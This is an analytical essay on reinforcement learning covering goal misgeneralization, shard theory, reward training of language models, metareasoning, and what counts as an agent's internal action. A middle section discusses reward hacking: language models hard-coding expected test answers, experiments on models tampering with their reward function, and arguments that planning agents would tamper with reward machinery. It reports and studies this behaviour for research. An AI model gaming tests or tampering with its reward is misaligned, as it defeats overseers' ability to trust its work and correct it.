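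In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that language models run into the same limit on hard problems, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and the program samples answers in groups of eight, only about 3 percent of the groups will contain a success. The model will therefore learn hardly anything from the problems it most needs to learn, though it will learn quickly from those it already solves occasionally.

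### When two computations earned the same reward

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a real counterpart of the corner-seeking mouse in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train agents on video games, including a maze game in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In another game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward.

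Success rates can obscure what an agent has learned to pursue. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.50 percent of the time and a standard agent got it 3.63 percentage points more often. The paper considers it plausible that this small advantage came only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. An agent heading for the exit can easily hit a coin on the way by accident, so a rate of about 59 percent might be mistaken for that of an agent that seeks coins somewhat clumsily.

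Varied training levels reduce the failure. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level went on to find coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear within increasingly large regions around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

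The update rule may explain why 2 percent of levels can be enough. In the other 98 percent, going right and going to the coin both succeed, and once the agent succeeds almost every time, those levels produce only small advantages. Most of the remaining learning comes from the few levels where the agent runs past the coin. This would work only if the agent sometimes picked up the coin in those levels, as an agent that jumps around obstacles often will.

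An agent's training history can show which features it might have learned to pursue without showing which one it did. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Color and shape had predicted the reward equally well during training, so nothing in the rewards favored either. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The researchers could find this preference for color only by putting color and shape on different objects. They expect agents to learn the feature that is simpler for the network, or the one that turns up more often than the reward.

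The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different features from the same runs, in which moving right, touching the end wall and getting the coin all happened together. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. Anyone predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall. This difference between actor and critic bears on the earlier question of whether an actor absorbs its critic's errors.

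Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether such an agent has a goal at all. They check whether its path is better predicted by assuming that it is pursuing one of many possible goals or that it is following some fixed rule that has no goal. If the first assumption predicts better and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a new square, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent "wants to go right" rests on experiments like the permeable wall.

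### Tendencies instead of a single goal

Sometimes it is inaccurate even to say that an agent learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. A tendency to move toward things that look like keys would explain this behavior better than a goal of owning many keys, since reaching the pictures would not give the agent any more.

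Shard theory, a research program that began in 2022, generalizes this kind of description. A shard is a computation that past reward has reinforced and that influences decisions in certain contexts. The standard example is a baby who tastes juice. The taste triggers reward, which strengthens whatever led the baby to drink, and the baby later reaches for juice in similar situations. Other shards might involve toys or adults. On this view, an agent is a collection of such tendencies, which may also influence internal choices, such as how long to think about a decision.

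The argument is strongest for policy-gradient training. A PPO agent's policy usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, so reward affects it only through the updates. The effect of a given reward therefore depends on which components were active at the time. Different situations activate different components, so a long and varied training run should produce many tendencies with different triggers. The mouse, with its cheese and corner components, is a simple example of the kind of agent shard theory describes.

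Shard theorists argue that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal square is the only red object in every maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue food, love and status. Some learning methods have been proven to find the best policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A Q-learning mouse that starts with estimates of zero and never makes a random move will repeat whichever route first leads it to cheese. If that is the long route through the corner, the mouse will never learn that the other route is better.

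An update changes the weights in whatever way would have made the rewarded action more likely. This description is more accurate than the common summary that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The lamp component gained influence without helping to earn the reward, and the update gave it a new connection instead of strengthening an old one. Shard theorists corrected an early version of their argument that had described reward only as reinforcing existing computations.

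Critics have asked what a shard is in a real network. The theory has no precise definition of one and no procedure for finding shards in a set of weights. In the theory's most concrete version, a network contains fairly separate subnetworks that each support a particular behavior and compete to determine the output. But a network might instead interpret the situation, choose one action and carry out only that one, with no competition between behaviors. Or its parts might be too entangled to divide into shards. The evidence was mixed when critics raised the question. Researchers had found fairly separate circuits in language models, but image-recognition networks built features out of one another in tangled layers. A defender could drop the claim about subnetworks and keep the claim that an agent's tendencies depend on context and past reward. That claim is easier to believe, but it doesn't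 help researchers find shards in the network.

A second criticism disputes some shard theorists' claims that an agent's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences but little on the design of its network, and that engineers could learn to produce the values they want by choosing the rewards. A critic pointed to small networks trained on modular addition. A transformer solved the task with three to five key frequencies, while a simpler kind of network used up to fifty. Even transformers with the same design and training data ended up with different frequencies when they started from different random weights. If the solution to an arithmetic task varies this much, an agent's values will be hard to predict from its reward schedule.

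The same critic also revived the argument from selection. As training covers more tasks, fewer features coincide with reward in all of them. Going right works in CoinRun, but not in a maze or when writing a sonnet. Broad training therefore removes tendencies that rely on such coincidences, and what survives might be close to a representation of reward itself. In reply, a leading shard theorist imagined a game with a glitch that gives a million points for 300 exact moves in a row. Training "selects" for that sequence in the sense that it would score best, but no agent will ever stumble on it, and updates can only favor what the agent does. This is a good answer to the claim that training must produce reward maximizers, but it is less effective against the narrower claim that broad training removes crude proxies, because randomizing 2 percent of CoinRun levels did roughly that.

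### Whether trained agents pursue reward itself

In this dispute, an agent pursues reward itself if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would choose a higher number in its reward register over putting the trash in the can. Getting a lot of reward is not enough to qualify, because an agent that pursues tidying for its own sake will also get a lot of reward if people reward it for tidying.

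In 2022, shard theorists argued against the idea that policy-gradient methods make reward-seeking an agent's main motive. They reasoned that an update would have to strengthen thoughts about reward, and the agent has none early in training. In their example, by the time the agent understands that a button delivers reward, it already has strong tendencies to deal with trash. If it cares about trash and can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, it has a reason not to press it.

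Since then, language models have often gamed their tests, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Many people took this as a refutation of the argument, but its leading proponent replied in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two things. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce output that scores well, as with the hard-coded answers. Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, by overwriting the reward function or searching for the input that a particular reward model scores highest. He holds that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually toward altering its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

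That result is evidence against a strong drive to tamper, but tampering is only one form of reward optimization. An agent could also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and its behavior might then look just like competent work. Its written reasoning wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be imitating texts about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, valuing it for its own sake, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

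The same essay withdraws part of the original case. A language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reward training begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur in its first training runs, and updates can strengthen them. According to the essay, reward optimization now looks more likely than it did in 2022, partly because models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and partly because it now looks easy to make a model prioritize reward on purpose, perhaps just by telling it to.

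He still predicts that it won't arise on its own, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a trained system that, across varied tasks, chooses more reward over completing the task more than 70 percent of the time when it can't have both. The behavior would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that promote reward-seeking. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, not just find unintended ways to complete the task. A separate prediction about the cause would fail if the behavior met these criteria and also turned up in a model that had read nothing about AI, survived the removal of stereotypes about bad AIs, or credibly came from reinforcement learning alone. These criteria are demanding, and an agent that valued reward but never had a chance to tamper with it wouldn't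 meet them.

Opponents say the argument covers the wrong kind of agent. A model-free agent, such as one trained with PPO, has learned responses to situations. A model-based agent predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If its predictions are accurate and include the machinery that delivers reward, it will rank tampering with that machinery highest whenever tampering yields the most reward. Opponents expect capable agents to plan this way increasingly, and so to pursue reward more closely as they become more capable. Even a model-free agent might come to pursue reward if it generalized well enough to form a broad concept of whatever earns reward.

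What a planning agent pursues depends on where its predictions come from. An agent that plans with the true reward function pursues reward, while one that searches with a learned critic, as AlphaZero does, pursues whatever the critic assigns high value. If the CoinRun agent searched using its own critic, it would plan its way to the end wall. Planning makes an agent better at reaching outcomes it estimates to be valuable, but it doesn't correct those estimates.

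Both sides also appeal to humans, who both plan and learn from reward. Most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect simulated pleasure, which suggests that they value things other than pleasure. Opponents reply that people estimate future reward crudely, and that the vivid thought of abandoning their families outweighs pleasure averaged over a distant future. It is hard to see what evidence would decide between these accounts, so the comparison with humans doesn't add much.

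An agent may also seek a high score without valuing it. For example, aliens might train a captive to predict their text and operate on the captive's brain after every mistake. If the answer key were in view, the captive would copy from it, because perfect scores would stop the surgery. The captive wants to avoid surgery, but an observer who saw only the scores and the copying might wrongly conclude that the captive cares about accurate prediction or about scores.

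### New abilities or new weights on old ones

A game-playing agent usually starts reward training with random weights, but a language model starts with everything it learned from predicting text, so what it could already do matters much more. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward training gives language models new abilities or makes them use old ones more often.

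Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 2 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Training raises A to 60 percent and lowers B to zero, so average success on a single attempt rises from 1.5 to 30 percent. With 256 attempts, the original model has a 99 percent chance of solving A and a 92 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model is almost certain to solve A but never solves B. Training has therefore lowered average pass@256 from about 96 to 50 percent.

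Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, coding and visual reasoning, with models that had learned from automatically checked answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. Given 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems before this training than after it. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve.

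A model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result. The researchers also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the original model, and the original model seemed likely to produce such answers itself. That test used only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

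The loss of variety described earlier accounts for only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k they tested.

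Cai and colleagues tried to train models to solve problems that the base models could not. They sampled each of five models 256 times per problem, picked 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to those. Then they applied ordinary GRPO and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over three math benchmarks, pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the base models, while GRPO without the teacher left it 0.5 points below. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model solves, but the new solutions may well have come from the teacher. The result for GRPO alone agrees with Yue and colleagues. Other groups have reported that much longer reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves without this kind of help, so the limit seen with GRPO alone may partly reflect short training runs.

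In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the internal features of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 600 steps of training on math. Following features can reveal what changed inside the model, which counting correct answers can't. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation pattern as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all 13 saved versions of the model together, so that a given feature meant the same thing throughout. Training a separate autoencoder on each version would have given dictionaries that don't match.

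Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was largest in the last layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that set off formulas. Those that grew weaker responded more to the content of the problems, such as objects and units. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without training it, and scored its answers strictly and leniently. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only if it was inside the markers required for the reward, while lenient scoring ignored the markers.

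| Model | Correct and in markers | Correct in any format | Used the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reward training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training more than tripled accuracy on the strict measure but hardly changed it on the lenient one, where the confidence intervals overlap widely. The original model often worked out the right answer but didn't put it where the grader checked for it. Adding the features reproduced the whole gain on the strict measure, although the abstract gives the recovered share as around 80 percent.

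Reward training teaches more than formatting. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, lenient accuracy reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the original model in that test. They also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 percent, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But training did more for arithmetic than strengthen a few features, since holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the original model gained only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training.

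Experiments that put worked examples in a model's prompt had similarly mixed results. On GSM8K, examples raised the original model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the 76.0 percent that the trained model reached without them. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, far short of the trained model's 61.4. Most of the gain on the easier problems, but not on the harder ones, was therefore possible without changing any weights. The feature study could also have missed a new ability, because its autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained.

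A learned habit can be closely tied to its context. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the model's answers on its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because it had learned to write only a bare answer in the required markers, which still earned the reward. On problems from other test sets, it still wrote solutions of normal length. Someone who watched it only on the training problems would have concluded that it had lost the ability to reason.

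These experiments mostly test single answers to math and coding problems. An agent that works through dozens of turns encounters states that its base model never produced, and Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction might lead to new abilities. Researchers can check a particular choice by putting the starting model in the same situation a few hundred times. If it takes the action in 5 of 200 samples and the trained agent takes it in 180, training made an existing option more common. If the starting model never takes the action in 200 samples, the action's probability could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Researchers can then search the training record for the first run in which the action appeared and the reward that followed.

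## Deciding which internal events count as actions

The mouse's training record lists its moves, and a language-model agent's record also includes all the reasoning the model wrote. Neither record usually includes the network's activations. Anyone searching a record for the first time an agent did something must first decide which of these events count as actions. External actions are easy to recognize because they change the environment or the reward function scores them. Internal actions don't change the environment, so recognizing them requires a different test.

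### A test with four parts

An event inside an agent is an internal action if it leaves the environment unchanged and meets four conditions:

- Selection: the agent scores several possible events, and one happens instead of the others.
- Dependence: the scores depend on the agent's state.
- Influence: the event changes the probabilities of later choices.
- Credit: training has made the event more or less likely according to the return that followed it.

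Selection doesn't have to be random. A program that always takes the highest-scoring option still rules out the others.

| Event | Selection | Dependence | Influence | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token sampled by a reward-trained model | yes | yes | usually | yes |
| The same token from a model trained only to predict text | yes | yes | usually | no |
| Memory write chosen by a trained policy | yes | yes | if the agent uses the memory | yes |
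| Decision to keep searching, made by a trained policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Search that always runs 800 simulations | no | no | yes | no |
| Activation of a fixed feature, such as the mouse's cheese component | no | yes | yes | only through its slope |

A model trained only to predict text doesn't meet the credit criterion, because its training adjusted each token's probability to match the text, without using a return. Selection can also be a matter of degree, since the model gives one token nearly all the probability where entropy is lowest. Testing for influence requires an experiment, because a model can write reasoning that its answer doesn't depend on.

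Memory writes and searches count only if the agent could have done otherwise. A program that copies every observation into a log doesn't choose what to remember. AlphaZero ran a fixed number of simulations in training, so its network never decided whether to continue searching. If engineers write a rule that stops the search once one move is far ahead, the program chooses whether to stop, but the rule still fails the credit requirement because training didn't shape it.

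The cheese component's activation depends on the maze and affects which way the agent turns, but the network calculates it directly from the input without scoring any alternative. Backpropagation did change the weights behind it, using the gradient of the action's probability, but training never compared runs from the same square with the component active and inactive. Therefore, not everything an ordinary network computes is an internal action. Random events can also fail to count as actions, for a different reason. AlphaZero's noise changes which moves the search examines, but it doesn't depend on how good those moves look in the current position.

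### What a computation is worth

Metareasoning means choosing which computations to perform before acting. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when two researchers independently proposed choosing computations by how much they would improve the decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory in the late 1980s. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined a computation's value as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations. The agent stops computing and acts when no computation has a positive value.

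Suppose a chess program must choose between move A, worth 0.6, and move B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.2. B is worth 0.55 on average, so the program plays A. If it first finds out what B is worth, it will play B half the time for 0.9 and A the other half for 0.6, which averages 0.75. Finding out therefore raises the expected value by 0.15, and is worthwhile if the computation it takes lowers the expected value by less than that.

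The search helps only when it changes the program's move. If A were worth 0.95, finding out about B would be useless, because A would be better either way. A less reliable search also helps less. If it identifies B's value correctly 80 percent of the time, the expected value rises only to 0.68. If it is correct 55 percent of the time, a single search is worth nothing, because even a favorable result raises the estimate for B only to 0.585, still below A's value. Two independent favorable results would raise it to 0.619, enough to change the move, so a pair of these searches is worth about 0.005 before accounting for the computation they use.

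A program that looks only one computation ahead would miss this and play A immediately. Hay and colleagues show that whenever such a program performs a computation, the best possible rule would also perform one, so the program may stop too early but never too late. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, acknowledged that looking only one computation ahead is untenable in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. Both programs used the same evaluation function, and theirs examined significantly fewer positions.

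Hay and colleagues write the choice of computations as a decision problem of its own. The state is the list of results so far, and the available actions are to perform another computation or to stop. Each computation costs c, and stopping earns the expected value of the move that looks best. A rule for choosing computations is then worth

E[−cN + max μᵢ],

where N is the number of computations performed and μᵢ is the final estimate for move i. They prove that the best rule performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. In the chess example, with a cost of 0.01 per computation, that is 0.15 / 0.01 = 15.

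A single decision can take much longer than average even under the best stopping rule. If favorable and unfavorable results keep canceling out, the rule may call for more computation even after deliberation has used more resources than the decision justified, because resources already used don't reduce the value of the next computation.

The best computation to run next can depend on the value of an option that the computation gives no information about. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, the first move is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and checking either one reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If a third move is known to be worth 0, the agent should check the first move first. If the third move is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, because it can fall back on the third if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. An explanation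 of why an agent checked one move before another may therefore need to include the value of a third move.

Programs like AlphaZero choose which lines to search using a formula from work on bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler loses money on every bad pull, whereas simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules therefore examine low-rated moves too rarely. Bandit rules also have no way to decide when to stop searching. The researchers' own rules, based on the value of computation, did better in one-shot decision problems and in Go.

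### What chooses the computation

Estimating what a search is worth is also a computation, and it takes time that the program could have spent searching. The program could first calculate whether the estimate is worth making, but that calculation raises the same question. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person can choose an amount, choose how to deliberate about amounts, or choose how to select a way of deliberating, and so on without end.

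*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects to a common formula for limited agents, in which the agent maximizes U − C instead of U, where U is the utility of a policy and C is the cost of evaluating it. Finding the policy with the highest U − C also has a cost, which the formula leaves out. Adding that cost creates another problem to solve, with another cost.

One answer, given by Lipman (1991) in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, is to accept the regress and continue it through infinitely many levels. The resulting model contains all of the agent's options, including every way of refining its view of them. The agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so no further choice remains. This makes the theory consistent, but as Thorstad points out, it is hard to believe that an agent with limited time faces a problem of infinite depth.

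A more practical answer is to optimize the program instead of each deliberation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that deciding how best to deliberate is often harder than the original decision. They propose judging an agent by whether its program is the best one its hardware could run in its environment. A designer can search for a good program in advance, and the program doesn't have to calculate whether each step is worth taking while it runs.

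Most of the search for a rule that chooses computations happens automatically during training. A trained network produces logits for "search again" and "move now", and the agent picks one. Nothing has to choose the calculation that produces those logits, because the network performs it at every step. Using a trained rule also avoids solving the problem of choosing computations exactly, which *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes as intractable, though it notes that some metareasoning can still be better than none. In the published version of *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested a learned rule on deciding when to stop, dividing computation between options, and planning, and it came close to the best possible performance in all three. It was also useful in a simulated emergency-management task, even when they counted the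 time spent choosing computations.

A trained rule ends the regress, but its choices can still be poor. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. He argues that their policy on when to check quick answers may be rational, because checking every answer would take too much effort, even though the reasoning behind this wrong answer was not. Similarly, an agent with a good rule for when to search will sometimes stop just before it would have found a better move.

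The trained rule also limits how we can explain an agent's choice to search. "The agent searched because searching was worth the time" describes Russell and Wefald's program, which estimated whether a search was worth the time before starting it. A policy trained with PPO may search simply because the logit for searching is higher, and it is higher because searching led to higher reward in similar situations during training. The agent may never have estimated the value of this search.

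### Memory writes, gates and options

An agent that sees only part of its environment may need a memory. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) describes work from 2001 in which Peshkin and colleagues gave an agent extra actions that write to a memory. The agent received the memory's contents as part of its input. Other researchers later used the same approach for robots.

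Suppose the mouse passes a lamp on entering the maze. A green lamp means the cheese is to the left of the junction and a red lamp means it is to the right, but the mouse can't see the lamp from the junction. Without memory, the mouse can choose correctly only half the time, but if it saves the lamp's color, it can choose correctly every time.

Early in training, the logits at the junction may not depend on the memory. The mouse then does equally well whether or not it saves the color, so the write has an advantage of zero. Using the memory doesn't increase reward either while its contents are unrelated to the lamp. The two behaviors have to develop together during training, perhaps starting from a slight dependence on memory in the initial weights. A lack of benefit from memory writes early in training therefore doesn't show that the memory is useless for the task.

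Many recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, control their memory with gates. A gate is usually a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies incoming information, so a gate at 0.7 lets 70 percent of the signal through. This blends two possibilities instead of choosing between them, so it doesn't meet the selection criterion. If the program instead opened the gate completely with probability 0.7, kept it shut otherwise, and used the return to credit that choice, opening the gate would be an internal action. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, includes learned gates for working memory among the human mental processes that researchers have modeled with reinforcement learning. Whether opening a gate counts as an action therefore depends on how the gate works.

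Options are sub-policies that an agent can choose as if each were a single action. For example, the mouse might have an option to follow the left-hand wall until the next junction. Choosing it affects many later moves, and training can credit the choice based on the return, so it meets the four conditions. But Hanna and Corrado note that in the standard framework the agent selects an option and takes its first step at the same moment. The choice is then the internal part of an external action and takes no extra time. In their own model, changing what the agent is set to do and then acting on it takes at least two steps, so switching takes time.

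### Actions as the output of internal choices

*Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation* (Catt, Hutter and Veness, 2021) makes a more radical proposal, treating every external action as the result of internal ones. Its chess agent picks a sequence of bits, which a decoder translates into a move. The decoder uses an action model that assigns a probability to each move, and it gives likely moves short codes. The policy keeps picking bits until the decoder produces a symbol that marks the end of a move, and the program then plays the move.

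Catt and colleagues trained an action model on grandmaster games and gave it a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. The usual reply, the pawn move a6, had the two-bit code 10. Nh6, which moves a knight to the edge of the board, had a 15-bit code. A policy that chose each bit by a fair coin flip would play a6 about a quarter of the time and Nh6 about once in 33,000 games. Even a random internal policy would therefore mostly play sensible moves. With a language model as the action model, a random policy would mostly write sensible text, which gives reward training a useful starting point.

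They also prove that the bit that completes a move has the same expected return as the move itself, so the agent can learn at the level of bits without changing what counts as success. This works only if the extra steps don't reduce the return. If each bit carried a discount of 0.9, a move with a 15-bit code would lose about four-fifths of its value before the program played it, and the agent would favor some moves merely because their codes were short.

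When training credits these bits by the return, they meet all four conditions, but they differ from the search in the chess example. A search can find that move B is worth 0.9, while a bit only narrows down which move the agent will make and adds no information about the position. Catt and colleagues call the sequence a period of private deliberation, but it could equally be described as spelling out a move. The tokens in a tool call work in the same way, whereas reasoning tokens can also produce intermediate results that the model's choice depends on.

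The proposal also shows how easy it is to describe internal actions that aren't there. Any choice among eight moves can be rewritten as three yes-or-no choices that, with the right probabilities, predict exactly the same moves, even if the program made a single draw from a softmax. An event should count as an internal action only if it takes place in the program, where a researcher could in principle change it and observe the effect.

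### Networks whose units are agents

In 1982, Harry Klopf suggested that individual neurons might work like reinforcement-learning agents. Hanna and Corrado mention later work, including a 2011 paper by Philip Thomas, on artificial networks in which each unit has its own stochastic policy. In the simplest version, each unit either fires or stays silent, with a probability that depends on its inputs. Every unit receives the same advantage, based on the whole agent's return.

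Ronald Williams showed in 1992 why this can work. Each unit uses the same update as the mouse did for its two exits, with firing and staying silent as the two actions. The probability of a whole firing pattern is the product of each unit's probability given its inputs, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per unit. Once the inputs are fixed, a unit's weights affect only its own term. Each unit can therefore update its weights without information about what the others did, and on average the updates still increase the expected return of the whole network.

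The method is noisy. Suppose 100 units each fire half the time, and each firing adds 0.01 to the return. Together, the other 99 units typically move the return up or down by about 0.05, which is five times one unit's effect. It takes about 400 runs for the estimate of that unit's effect to be twice its standard error. In an ordinary network, backpropagation can calculate from a single run how every unit affected the probability of the chosen action.

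A firing in one of these networks meets all four conditions if it affects later choices. Calling it thinking would overstate it, since a single firing may mean nothing. Meeting the conditions shows only that training could strengthen an event by trying it and scoring what followed. In the networks that PPO and GRPO usually train, units don't have random policies of their own, so the idea that each neuron is an agent doesn't apply.

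### Internal actions in language agents

Designers of language-model agents often label some steps as internal actions before any reward training. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between writing thoughts and using tools. They extended the agent's set of possible actions to include any text. A search returns a result from outside, while a thought changes only the text the model reads at the next step.

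CoALA, a framework that Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides the internal actions of language agents into retrieval, reasoning and learning. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the contents of working memory to produce new ones, and learning writes to long-term memory. External actions include using tools, moving a robot and talking to people.

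These labels describe what a step does, not how the agent came to take it. ReAct's main experiments prompted a model with worked examples rather than training it by reward, so its thoughts don't meet the credit criterion. Training the same model with GRPO could make them internal actions in the full sense. Retrieval doesn't meet the selection criterion if the program automatically fetches the three most similar notes before every turn, but it can if the model decides whether to search and what to search for.

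Writing to long-term memory raises two further difficulties. First, a note is internal if it goes in a private file but external if it goes in a shared folder, because there it changes what other people and programs see. Second, the benefits of a note may come in a later run. If training credits each action only with the return from its own run, the note gets no credit for those benefits, and training may even discourage writing it because writing takes time.

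### Whether training can strengthen an internal action the agent never took

The dispute over whether agents come to pursue reward was partly about whether a policy gradient can strengthen an internal action the agent has never taken, such as considering how to get more reward. One side argued that it can't. The other side imagined a network with a parameter that controls how hard the agent tries to get reward. They argued that if trying harder would earn more reward, the gradient would increase that parameter, even if the agent had never tried hard before.

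Separating the average gradient from the gradient of a particular batch of runs resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two exits, and the mouse gets a reward of 1 for taking the correct exit and 0 otherwise. Before turning, the mouse recalls the layout of the maze with probability p = 0.01. This internal action, called "look first", raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9.

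The mouse's overall chance of success is 0.4 + 0.5p, or 0.405. Its slope with respect to the logit of looking is 0.5 · p · (1 − p) = 0.00495. Because the slope is positive, the average gradient update makes looking more likely, even though the mouse rarely looks.

Instead of sampling whether to look, the network could give the result of looking a weight of 0.01 in every choice. If its chance of success is still 0.4 plus half the weight, the slope is again 0.00495. The two designs have the same average gradient but learn from different runs. The table gives the gradient on the logit after a single run, before multiplying by the step size, when the program subtracts the average return of 0.405.

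| What happened in the run | Sampled looking | Blended looking |
|---|---|---|
| Looked and succeeded | +0.589 | every run includes some looking |
| Looked and failed | −0.401 | every run includes some looking |
| Didn't look and succeeded | −0.006 | +0.0073 |
| Didn't look and failed | +0.004 | +0.0034 |

(For blended looking, the last two rows cover all successes and all failures.)

With blended looking, every run raises the logit, because the program can calculate how a slightly larger weight would have changed the probability of the chosen exit. With sampled looking, 99 percent of the average gradient comes from the 1 percent of runs in which the mouse looks. In 82 percent of batches of 20 runs, the mouse never looks, so those batches provide no evidence of what looking is worth, as with the untried gap in the wall.

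Both sides were therefore right about some agents. Training can't reinforce a sampled thought for its results if the thought never occurs, although training on similar thoughts may still make it more likely. In the blended case, a continuous computation is already slightly active in every run, so it can grow from a very small weight without ever being selected. A language model's written thoughts fit the sampled case, while computations within a single pass through an ordinary network are closer to the blended case.

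Blending helps only if the network already has something useful to blend in. If it can't yet recall the layout of the maze, increasing the weight on looking won't improve the choice, and the slope is zero. The slope also shrinks with that weight, and is about a hundred times smaller at 0.0001 than at 0.01. One participant objected on these grounds that imagining a parameter for pursuing reward assumes most of what needs explaining. A newly initialized network may have no direction in its weights that corresponds to pursuing reward, or may have one that doesn't improve its choices. The calculation doesn't rule out either possibility, because it is based on the assumption that looking works.

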